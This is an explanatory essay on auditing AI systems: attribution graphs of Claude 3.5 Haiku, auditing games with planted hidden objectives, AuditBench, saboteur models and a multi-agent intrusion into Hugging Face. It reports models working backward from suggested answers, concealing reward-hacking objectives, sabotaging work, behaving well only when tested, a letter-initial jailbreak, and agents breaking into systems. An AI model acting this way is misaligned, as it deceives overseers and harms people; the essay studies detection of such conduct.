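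DO-331, a 2011 supplement to the aviation industry's main software guidance, DO-178C, covers the use of models in software development. It distinguishes a specification model, which sets out what the software must do, from a design model, which has enough detail to produce code. The RSML description of TCAS II resembles a specification model. Engineers must derive a design model from requirements written outside it, so that reviewers have something to check it against.

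Reviewers may examine the design model instead of the generated code if the company has qualified the code generator by giving the certification authority evidence that it translates correctly. For the most critical software, this evidence must be about as rigorous as the evidence for the flight software. SCADE has a generator that meets this standard. Simulink users commonly review the generated code or use a separate tool to compare it with the model. Either way, they must still test the compiled program. Car makers follow a different standard, ISO 26262, under which they must also justify their confidence in such tools.

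With a qualified generator, reviewers have to trust the people who built and qualified it instead of trusting each programmer to read the drawing correctly. This is an improvement if many projects use the same generator, because they share the work of checking it and a fault has more chances to be found. But an unnoticed fault can also reach all of them.

Reviewers still need to know how the generator turns a drawing into code. In Stateflow, the program runs parallel states one after another, in the order given by small numbers in their corners, even though the states look simultaneous. It also tries the arrows leaving a state in numbered order. If engineers had drawn the TCAS II sensitivity levels this way, the program would always have moved from level 4 to the same level, and testers would have seen consistent behaviour. The choice between level 2 and level 5 might then have depended on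 which arrow someone happened to draw first.

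## Graphs of a language model's internal steps

Developers train a language model on text, which sets the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. Nobody diagrams the model's internal steps beforehand or specifies the numbers in a requirements document, and nobody can read the numbers directly. Reviewers who want a diagram of those steps have to extract one while the model runs, and it covers only that run.

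In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published two papers on attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a node-link diagram of the internal steps that led a language model from one prompt to one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for producing these graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

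### A copy made of readable parts

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one token at a time. The text passes through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, and a block of artificial neurons then processes the information at each token. Individual neurons make poor boxes for a diagram because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things, so its box would have no sensible label.

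Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to match the neurons' output closely while using few features at a time. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers treat as standing for one concept, such as Texas. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, and on average about 235 of them are active at any one token.

Replacing the neurons with the features gives a replacement model, an imperfect copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best copy chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the copy by adding back the difference between it and the original at every layer. They also fix the attention to its values from the original model's run on that prompt. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same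 output as the original, but because the corrections guarantee this match, it is no evidence that the copy reaches the output by the same steps.

For that one prompt, features in the corrected copy affect one another by simple addition. The link from feature s to feature t has the weight

link(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activity adds to t. To take invented numbers, if "Texas" receives 6 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and −2 from a feature for another state, its total input is 5. If the total passes the feature's threshold, the feature is active and sends links of its own.

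### Pruning by influence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links, so the researchers prune it:

1. They ignore the signs of the links and scale the links entering each node so that they add up to 1. The scaled links form a matrix, A.
2. They add up the strength of every path between every pair of nodes:

   B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A graph of a language model's internal steps can be simplified by keeping the nodes and links that most influence the output. Matrix A holds the direct links between nodes, A² holds the two-step paths, and so on, with each path's strength equal to the product of its links. Matrix B adds these matrices together and gives each node's influence on the output. If several outputs are likely, the method averages the influence over them, weighted by probability. It keeps the most influential nodes, up to about 80% of the total influence.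 It then scores each remaining link by multiplying its scaled weight by the influence of the node it enters, and keeps the highest-scoring links, up to about 98% of the total.

An invented graph for the output "Austin" shows how the first four steps work. "Austin" gets 0.3 of its input from "Texas", 0.2 from "say a capital", 0.2 from "Dallas" and 0.05 from each of six minor features. "Texas" gets all its input from "Dallas", and "say a capital" gets all its input from "capital".

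| Feature | Direct | Through another feature | Influence | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.2 | 1 × 0.3 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Texas | 0.3 | | 0.3 | 53% |
| Say a capital | 0.2 | | 0.2 | 67% |
| Capital | | 1 × 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Six minor features | 0.3 | | 0.3 | 100% |

The rule keeps the first four features and drops the six minor ones. "Capital" survives although it has no direct link to the output.

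On real graphs, pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and all but one in 500 of the links. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, far more than people could follow in the path-tracing experiments. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say that they chose them by hand to get graphs of a manageable size. For one prompt, they show what other thresholds would have done:

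| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features still in the graph, with more weight given to important nodes. At the default setting, the graph has about as many nodes as a person can comfortably read, but about 30% of the weighted input comes from sources the reader cannot see.

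The rule ranks nodes by their effect on the next token, which may not match their importance to a safety review. A weak feature for "this request is dangerous" could matter most to a reviewer and still fall below the threshold.

Researchers then group the remaining features by hand. For example, one prompt asks for the acronym of an organisation with "Digital" in its name, and three features respond to that word in different contexts. The acronym depends only on the word starting with D, so the researchers treat the three as one supernode, a group of features with a single label. They tried to automate this step, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the final simplified diagrams account for, because those diagrams leave out necessary but dull steps.

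### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Haiku might do something similar, or it might have memorised the ending from a sentence in its training data. The answer is "Austin" either way, so the output alone doesn't show which of these happened.

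The researchers computed the graph for the token "Austin" and pruned it. They then looked at examples of text that activate each feature, labelled the features and grouped them into supernodes. In simplified form, the main ones are:

```
       +------------------------------------------------------+
  +---------+     +---------------+     +------------+        |
  | Dallas  |---->| Texas         |---->|            |        v
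  +---------+     +---------------+     | Say Austin |----> Austin
  +---------+     +---------------+     |            |
  | Capital |---->| Say a capital |---->|            |
  +---------+     +---------------+     +------------+
```

The graph contains both explanations. One path goes through "Texas", and the long arrow at the top goes directly from "Dallas" to the answer.

These findings describe the corrected copy, so the researchers next intervened in Haiku itself. They had already finalized their labels and groups, so they could not adjust the diagram to fit the results. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly changed "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku continued with something that was not a capital.

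For the most convincing test, the researchers first traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with "California" in the position of "Texas". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If Haiku had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this swap should not have produced the capital of California.

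Some of the other results are weaker evidence. The way the researchers intervene can make one feature's direct effect on another follow almost automatically from the link in the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the output. They also had to push features well below zero, because switching them off often changes too little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is because the features capture only part of the mechanism. The swap shows that Haiku can use a "Texas" step, but not how much of the original answer came through that step rather than the shortcut.

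### Hours and yield

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture in one to two hours. Tests such as the swap can take longer. The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. On those figures, each insight takes four to eight hours of skilled reading, plus the tests. They say the success rate is hard to quantify, and they built the tool and decided what counted as insight themselves.

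One of their successes matters for safety because the graph showed where Haiku got a number when its written reasoning did not show this. They gave Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate, and told it that someone had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote out what looked like a calculation and gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph showed that the 0.8 came from the suggested answer. The next step in the problem was to multiply by 5, so Haiku had worked backward from 4 to 4 / 5 = 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku changed its written reasoning to reach them. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 64, which Haiku can calculate, the suggested answer did not change the result.

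Someone who read only the written steps might have accepted them. But the researchers already suspected what they would find, and they acknowledge that an auditor would often have no such suspicion.

### What the graph leaves out

The differences that the researchers add back to correct the copy appear in the graph as error nodes. These feed into other nodes, but they have no inputs and nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's response to a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for a program to find passwords. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder is probably less accurate on unusual text because its training data contained little of it. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual text, so the graphs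 may be least informative on the prompts that most concern safety reviewers.

The graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular parts of the text. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. The graph correctly shows that a feature for text following "(B)" led to the answer. This doesn't help a reviewer who wants to know how Haiku picked out 1945, because that happened through attention, which the method holds fixed. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made their graphs almost useless for many prompts.

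The default graph also omits features that stayed inactive. In one attempt to get around Haiku's safeguards, the initials of four harmless words spelled "bomb", and the user asked how to make one. Haiku wrote out the word, began to comply, and refused only at the start of its next sentence. A reviewer would want to know why it didn't refuse sooner. To find out, the researchers had to compare the graph with one for a plain request, guess that Haiku had not connected the word "bomb" with the request for instructions, and test the guess. When they strongly activated a "make a bomb" feature on that word, Haiku could refuse at once.

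The largest omission is the tokens and prompts that nobody traced. Each graph covers one token of one answer, so tracing a 300-token answer completely would take 300 graphs, or 300 to 600 hours of reading. A differently worded prompt would need new graphs, and their boxes may differ. Ameisen and colleagues tried twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. An attribution graph covers a single case, whereas a function table at Darlington covered every combination of the inputs that its authors had listed.

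### Software that groups and labels features

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make these graphs with circuit-tracer, an open-source library, and view them on Neuronpedia, a website that shows features and graphs for selected models. Grouping the features was still the slow part, and three papers from 2026 automate it in different ways.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) test each feature on four or five short sentences that a language model writes about the concepts in the original prompt. Fixed rules then label each feature by where it is active. One feature in the Dallas graph was most active on the word "is", so it looked like a feature for "is". In the extra sentences it was most active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so the rules labelled it "say capital". A reader who doubts a label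 can trace it to the rule that produced it.

The researchers used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Its graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features, and the software grouped 458 of them into eight supernodes. A graph that people had labelled by hand for Neuronpedia, using the same prompt, had 21 features in five supernodes. The software's version had a completeness of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for the hand-labelled one.

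Birardi and Paulo then used the labels to swap one state for another, as Anthropic had done with Texas and California. The answer changed to the intended capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% when they used randomly chosen features from the same layers. In swaps meant to produce "Austin", where they could compare the software's labels with human ones, the software's supernodes worked for 40 of 49 states and the human supernodes for 38, although the human supernodes were far smaller.

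On other subjects, the swaps worked for 77.8% of pairs when the prompt asked for the author of a book, 41.7% when it asked for the founder of a company and 18.9% when it asked for the first name of a painter. These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried up to seven combinations of supernodes for each pair, adjusted the strength and counted the pair as a success if any attempt worked. They tested the random features in a similar way.

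In *ADAG* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues work with neurons instead of transcoder features. For each neuron, their software calculates which words in the prompt activated it and which next words it promotes, then groups neurons with similar profiles. One language model writes a label for each group. A second model is given only the label and predicts the profile, and the label scores higher the more closely this prediction matches the real profile. On eight groups that people had picked out for the Dallas prompt, an expert's labels and the software's scored almost the same for what activates a group (0.779 and 0.774). The software's labels scored higher for what a group promotes (0.812 against 0.648), though it could write 20 labels for each group and keep the best.

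When the researchers ran the whole process on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the software labelled one group "Dallas Texas". Switching that group off lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, which suggests that the label was roughly accurate.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use the simplest method, which is to ask a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group the features based on their descriptions. They tested this on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 of them, the software found a supernode for the middle step, such as "Texas". In two of the other three, it missed features that were there, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features. The test measured how often the software misses a step that people expect to find, but not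 how often it would invent one.

The software did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture what earlier researchers had found. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features computes that the sum is near 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. A label such as "numbers" would fit both sets without explaining what either does. The software uses only descriptions of the features, not their layers, their positions in the prompt or the links between them, which a person tracing the graph would use to tell such features apart.

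### A thousand graphs by hand and by machine

Patel and colleagues spent about $0.05 on a graph pruned to 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 on a denser one with around 585. The table compares these costs with the cost of reading by hand, assuming a researcher's time costs $100 an hour.

| | One graph | 1,000 graphs |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1–2 hours | 1,000–2,000 hours ($100,000–$200,000) |
| By machine, 40–80 features | $0.05 | $50 |
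| By machine, about 585 features | $0.60 | $600 |

Doing the work by hand would take one person six months to a year. Doing it by machine costs less than a hundredth as much, even for the denser graphs.

However, the two sums pay for different results: a researcher's hour or two produces an explanation of how the model reached its answer, while the software produces a set of named groups. The cheapest graphs also keep only 40% of the total influence, compared with Anthropic's default of 80%. The table leaves out the cost of training a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this takes 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion parameters.

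Patel and colleagues labeled 1,000 graphs, using short passages from Wikipedia. They had another language model, GPT-5.4, rate how interesting each graph was, and read the ten that passed this filter. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, the text said that a highway begins to follow "the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the passage had not mentioned water, and the model went on to name the Fork of the Flathead River, so it may have been planning ahead. In the other, features for several Academy Award categories were active at once.

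Two out of ten is close to the one in four that Anthropic's researchers reported without any filter. The comparison is loose because the models and standards differ, but it gives no sign that the filter found the graphs most worth reading. Human reading time also became the main expense. Even at ten minutes per graph, reading ten graphs would cost about $170, more than three times the cost of labelling all 1,000.

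The other 990 graphs matter more for a safety review because nobody read them, and the filter was set to find interesting graphs rather than dangerous ones. A reviewer could set the filter to find signs of danger instead, but would then need to know how often it misses them.

### Who checks the labelling model

Other language models do much of the checking. Patel and colleagues compared their automatic supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In their test, a language model saw a supernode's description and had to pick out its member from ten descriptions of features. It succeeded 66.6% of the time with the human-made supernodes and 80.8% with automatic ones of similar size. But a language model also wrote all the descriptions for both kinds of supernode. The test shows that the automatic groups make sense to a language model, but they could do so even if the network being studied did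 not use the features that way. Patel and colleagues got similar results with a different judge, though both judges could make the same mistakes.

Results from Arora and colleagues show how a reasonable label can mislead a reviewer. They studied a prompt in which a hurried user asks which of five leftover pills to take, and Llama sometimes advises taking all five. They switched off several groups of neurons or doubled their activity, one group at a time, collected 50 answers for each change, and had a language model count the harmful ones.

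| Label of the group | Harmful answers, group off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| (No change to the model) | 28% | 28% |
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Switching off the first group made harmful advice much more common, as its label suggests. Two other groups had the opposite effect from what their labels suggest. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful answers, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled Llama's rate of harm. The labels summarise what activates a group and which words it promotes next, which may be a poor guide to its effect on the whole answer. A developer who trusted the labels and strengthened "medication safety deflection" would probably have made the model no safer, and might have made it worse.

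People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label because they could plot the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They point out that the many kinds of refusal feature must be much harder to label, because there is no complete list of harmful requests to test them on.

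Interventions are the best check available because they test a label against the network instead of against another reader's opinion. A computer can run thousands of them, as Birardi and Paulo did, though someone has to know what result to expect. People can look up state capitals in an atlas, but they have no comparable reference for a flaw that nobody knows about, unless researchers plant one and ask others to find it.

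### Graphs as evidence in a safety case

Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on their method for safety audits. They think the method would very likely miss the computation that mattered, and they say that finding no problem should only slightly lower a reviewer's estimate of the danger.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden flaw. Suppose also that tracing would reveal such a flaw a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. The quarter is borrowed from the share of prompts that gave insight, because nobody has measured the real rate. If the tracing finds nothing, the chance of a flaw becomes

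(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

If tracing caught nine in ten flaws, the same clean result would lower the chance to about 1.1%. How much a clean result lowers the chance therefore depends almost entirely on the detection rate.

Developers often release a model with a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. If they used attribution graphs there to support a claim of safety, they would need to report that detection rate, or at least how many prompts they traced, how they chose them and how many of the graphs they could not interpret. Showing a specific problem takes less evidence. If a graph indicates that a model is working backward from a suggested answer, one well-chosen intervention can confirm it.

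## A blind audit of a model with a hidden objective

Nobody has measured how often attribution graphs would reveal a dangerous flaw, but researchers have tested other ways of inspecting a model by planting a flaw in it for people to find. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described one such test, an "auditing game," in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Most of their teams could inspect the model's features, search its training data and question it, so another issue is how much the features helped.

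### Planting the objective

Developers often train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, a second model that stands in for human judges. If the reward model has a bias, the language model can raise its score by exploiting the bias instead of giving a better answer. Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude the hidden objective of exploiting such biases. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they taught it about a set of 52 fictional biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish.

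Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They followed the original's three stages, with a simpler training method in the middle one:

1. The model trained on invented documents that described the biases.
2. It trained on pairs of answers to ordinary requests and learned to favour the answer that exploited more of the biases.
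3. Another model wrote questions designed to draw out a confession, and further training steered the Llama model towards answers that revealed nothing.

The researchers left five biases out of the middle stage, and the model learned to exploit those too, although it had only read about them. This suggests that the training had produced a general tendency to please reward models, not just a set of separate habits. A team that noticed the chocolate would have found only one effect of that tendency.

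### What the four teams could see

Three of the four teams had samples of the model's training data and its weights, the numbers set by training. All three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it. Planting the objective had taken months, while Marks told VentureBeat that the audits took a few days.

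With only four teams, this result is only suggestive evidence that access matters. If one team was bound to fail for an unrelated reason, such as having less experience, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The result also can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because all the successful teams had both. Searching the data could have led them directly to documents about the biases. The weights let them look for features connected with the objective, and VentureBeat reports that researchers found some that were active even on innocuous requests.

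Questioning could also work if it avoided the assistant's usual role, because training had taught the model to keep the objective out of the assistant's replies but not out of everything else it might write. When researchers had the model write the user's next message, it sometimes revealed the objective. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a success rate of 1.2% for this method in the original study, and 11.4% for having the model complete a third-person passage about the assistant. Neither method worked on the Llama version after its third stage of training, so auditors can't count on this weakness in another model.

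### Reading one feature

The features in the game came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a model's internal activity from a small number of features at a time. Nobody names the features during training, so a reviewer has to infer what each one stands for, usually in a feature browser such as Neuronpedia. The browser typically shows a suggested label for each feature and passages in which the feature was most active, with the relevant words highlighted.

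A reviewer cannot open millions of these views, so the first step is to rank the features. For the Llama model, Sheshadri and colleagues measured every feature's activity at the token that introduces the assistant's reply and added it up over all the prompts from the middle stage of training. They then examined the 20 features with the highest totals, among which number 30277 stood out.

| Text examined | What activated feature 30277 |
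|---|---|
| Chats with the altered model | Country populations in brackets, needless decimal places, film recommendations, encouragement to vote |
| The invented documents | Descriptions of the biases, and mentions of the Oxford study that had supposedly found them |
| Ordinary chats with the original model | Chemistry terms and technology, including machine learning |

Populations, decimal places and films have little in common except that they all appear on the list of biases, so a reviewer who saw them together under one feature would have good reason to look for a shared cause. But the researchers already knew the cause, and they say they are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped an auditing team. They used a publicly available autoencoder, while the one in the original game was trained on the invented documents, which may have made the relevant features easier to find.

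The same feature looks different in ordinary chats. Someone who examined it in the original model would probably label it "technical text" and move on. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that a feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge, because the bridge activates it most strongly, is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge. A label like this can give a reviewer a false sense of security.

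### Agents as auditors

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents (language models that can use tools over many steps) can start afresh as often as researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent won the Marks game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had also used the game while developing the agent.

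From the repeated attempts, Anthropic also found that searching the training data by meaning and using interpretability tools, such as feature inspection, were both key to winning. That fits the human teams' result, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of probing conversations with each model and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. A person still had to read the many transcripts it flagged. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested how much that reading contributes. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, with scores and a summary report for each model. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's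 real audits, then classified all five models correctly within two hours, which random guessing would achieve one time in 32.

The summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the evidence against the other two in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it combined thousands of notes. Bowman found it by opening the transcripts with the highest scores. He needed the scores to choose which transcripts to read, because reading all 2,100 would have left him less than four seconds for each. But if he had read only the summaries, he would have missed two saboteurs, just as readers of a hierarchical diagram can miss what is inside a closed box.

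Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide from an audit, which made the test easier. But the two harmless models misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases, so the saboteurs stood out less.

### When a good tool does not help its user

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger set of planted flaws. They gave each copy of a Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model to conceal it, which made 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

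The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 attempts per set. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with another model writing a varied batch of openings | 58.0% |
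| Text completion, with the agent writing its own openings | about 35% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In text completion, the audited model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. It was the best tool when another model wrote the text to be continued, but it made no difference when the agent had to write that text itself. The agent never used the tool in two-thirds of those attempts.

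Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, where a tool can produce good evidence when researchers test it alone but still not help the auditor who receives it. Features gave little benefit overall, even after software had filtered out groups of features with no common theme. In one case, the hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. One feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, was a direct clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never looked for the cheating.

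Features did help to expose a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. In one version of that model, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and eight with features, but in 15 with batches of generated openings.

Other tools misled the agent. In attempts where it read the Petri summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone, and in half of those attempts it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. The change meant to make the model honest often made it confess to faults it did not have, which the agent then investigated.

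Differences between the tests may explain why prompting worked well in AuditBench, while the team that could only use prompts lost the 2025 game. The AuditBench agents had no training data to search, and several of the planted behaviours appeared in ordinary answers. The most successful prompting tools also required more control over the text than an ordinary customer has. A more capable auditor might make better use of the features. The results for Haiku 4.5 are good evidence against judging a tool only by what it displays, but they don't establish what a skilled person could do with it.

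### Reading every feature

A search through selected features can miss the one that matters, so a reviewer might try to read them all. *Critiques of Interpretability*, from a textbook by the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), calls this enumerative safety. If every feature had a reliable meaning and none was dangerous, the full list would be evidence that a dangerous behaviour was absent, which no number of successful searches can provide.

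Anthropic's 2024 work gives an idea of the scale. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of that time. In a later version of the paper, Templeton (2026) gives the largest set as 34 million features. At one minute each, reading them would take

34,000,000 / 60 ≈ 567,000 hours

or about 283 years of full-time work for one person. That is roughly three times the estimated effort of the Darlington inspection. At $100 an hour it would cost about $57 million, which a large AI company could afford, and language models could do much of the labelling. Reading time alone therefore doesn't rule the idea out.

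A more serious problem is that the list would be incomplete. All 34 million features came from the model's middle layer. Even there, an autoencoder rebuilds the model's activity only approximately, and no feature accounts for the rest. Attribution graphs have a similar remainder in their error nodes. A reviewer could approve every feature on the list without examining any of this unexplained activity. The essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the strong version of the claim that models work through features is probably false, and that if it is, enumerating features may be a poor strategy.

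A list of harmless features also does not establish that they are harmless together. CeSIA objects that risk often comes from high-level behaviour rather than individual features. Checking every pair of features would mean about 580 trillion checks, and even a single feature's significance can change. A reviewer could reasonably have approved feature 30277 as "technical text" before the training that tied it to the hidden objective.

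### From planted flaws to unplanted ones

Marks told VentureBeat that developers might one day give a model to people known to be good at finding hidden goals, and treat their failure to find one as some assurance that the model has none. As with attribution graphs, the strength of that assurance depends on the detection rate. In AuditBench, the detection rate with the best tool was 86.6% for behaviours planted through documents and protected by the weaker concealment training. For behaviours planted through example conversations and protected by the stronger training, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

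Suppose again that a reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion of a hidden flaw and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the suspicion becomes:

| Detection rate | Remaining chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 86.6% | 0.0134 / (0.0134 + 0.90) ≈ 1.5% |
| 22.2% | 0.0778 / (0.0778 + 0.90) ≈ 8.0% |

The auditor of a real model doesn't know which rate is closer, because nobody knows how an unplanted flaw would have arisen. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted flaws may be easier to find, since narrow training alters a small, readable part of a model, while a flaw from ordinary training might be more diffuse. On the other hand, a model with an accidental flaw might not have been trained to hide it. A method that fails on planted flaws deserves little trust when it finds nothing wrong with a real model, but success on planted flaws doesn't give a detection rate for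 other kinds.

The assumption about false alarms is generous too. Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, and the agent had to give ten guesses, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would accuse a sound model. When Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, their early reward schemes taught agents to invent alarming findings or announce conclusions they had not established. The researchers then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and mixed in models with nothing planted to keep false alarms rare. On their tests, Haiku 4.5 trained this way matched Claude Opus 4.6 without the training.

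Auditing tools have also found behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. On 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tests, those sentences indicated that Claude had recognised the problem as a test. The figure for real conversations was under 1%. The tool also seems to help auditors find planted motives. The software company MindStudio reports that they succeeded 12–15% of the time with it and less than 3% of the time without it.

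The sentences still need independent checking, because a tool can reconstruct a model's activity accurately without explaining it correctly. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers started such a tool from implausible guesses about what a model's activity meant. After training, the tool rebuilt that activity nearly as accurately as a normal version did, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

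If the 26% figure is even roughly right, audits by conversation have a problem, because a model that recognises a test could behave well only while the test lasts. Treutlein and colleagues list saboteurs of this kind as future work, so their audit's success with the three overt saboteurs is little evidence that it would catch one that behaves well only during tests.

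## Records and code produced by many AI agents

People who review a group of AI agents have to deal with whatever the agents have already produced, whereas an auditor who questions a single model can choose how much text to read. The agents' output is mainly code and traces, which record each agent's messages, reasoning and actions in order.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave access to its records to three outside investigators, two from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages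 and files on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

### How long a full reading would take

At 30 seconds an item, reading everything on the board would take

70,000 × 30 seconds = 2,100,000 seconds ≈ 580 hours

or nearly 15 weeks of full-time work. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, which comes to 180 hours if all three worked ten hours a day. Thirty seconds is also optimistic. About 6,000 of the items were whole files, and many messages were strings of abbreviations that the investigators found hard to interpret without knowing what the writer was doing at the time.

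Cost alone did not rule out having people read the board. At $100 an hour, the work would have cost about $58,000, and 15 people could have finished it in a week. The investigators spent roughly $400,000 of free OpenAI credits on running language models.

The traces were the larger problem. There were about 1,300, and many were millions of tokens long. If each had just one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one trace and 65,000 hours to read them all. That is more than 30 years of full-time work. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the investigators run up to 400 million tokens a minute through its models, enough to process the same amount of text once in under four minutes.

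### What people read and what language models read

The investigators gave most of the reading to analysis agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran twelve sweeps, METR's term for having the model search every trace for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to delete messages. In each sweep, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote up its conclusions.

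The investigators themselves read many of the messages and selected passages from many traces. Analysis agents had picked most of those passages, but OpenAI's researchers suggested some and the investigators chose others at random. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and for three of the twelve sweeps the investigators had no time to make much use of the final results. These write-ups let the three investigators cover an enormous record, but they had to take much of it on trust.

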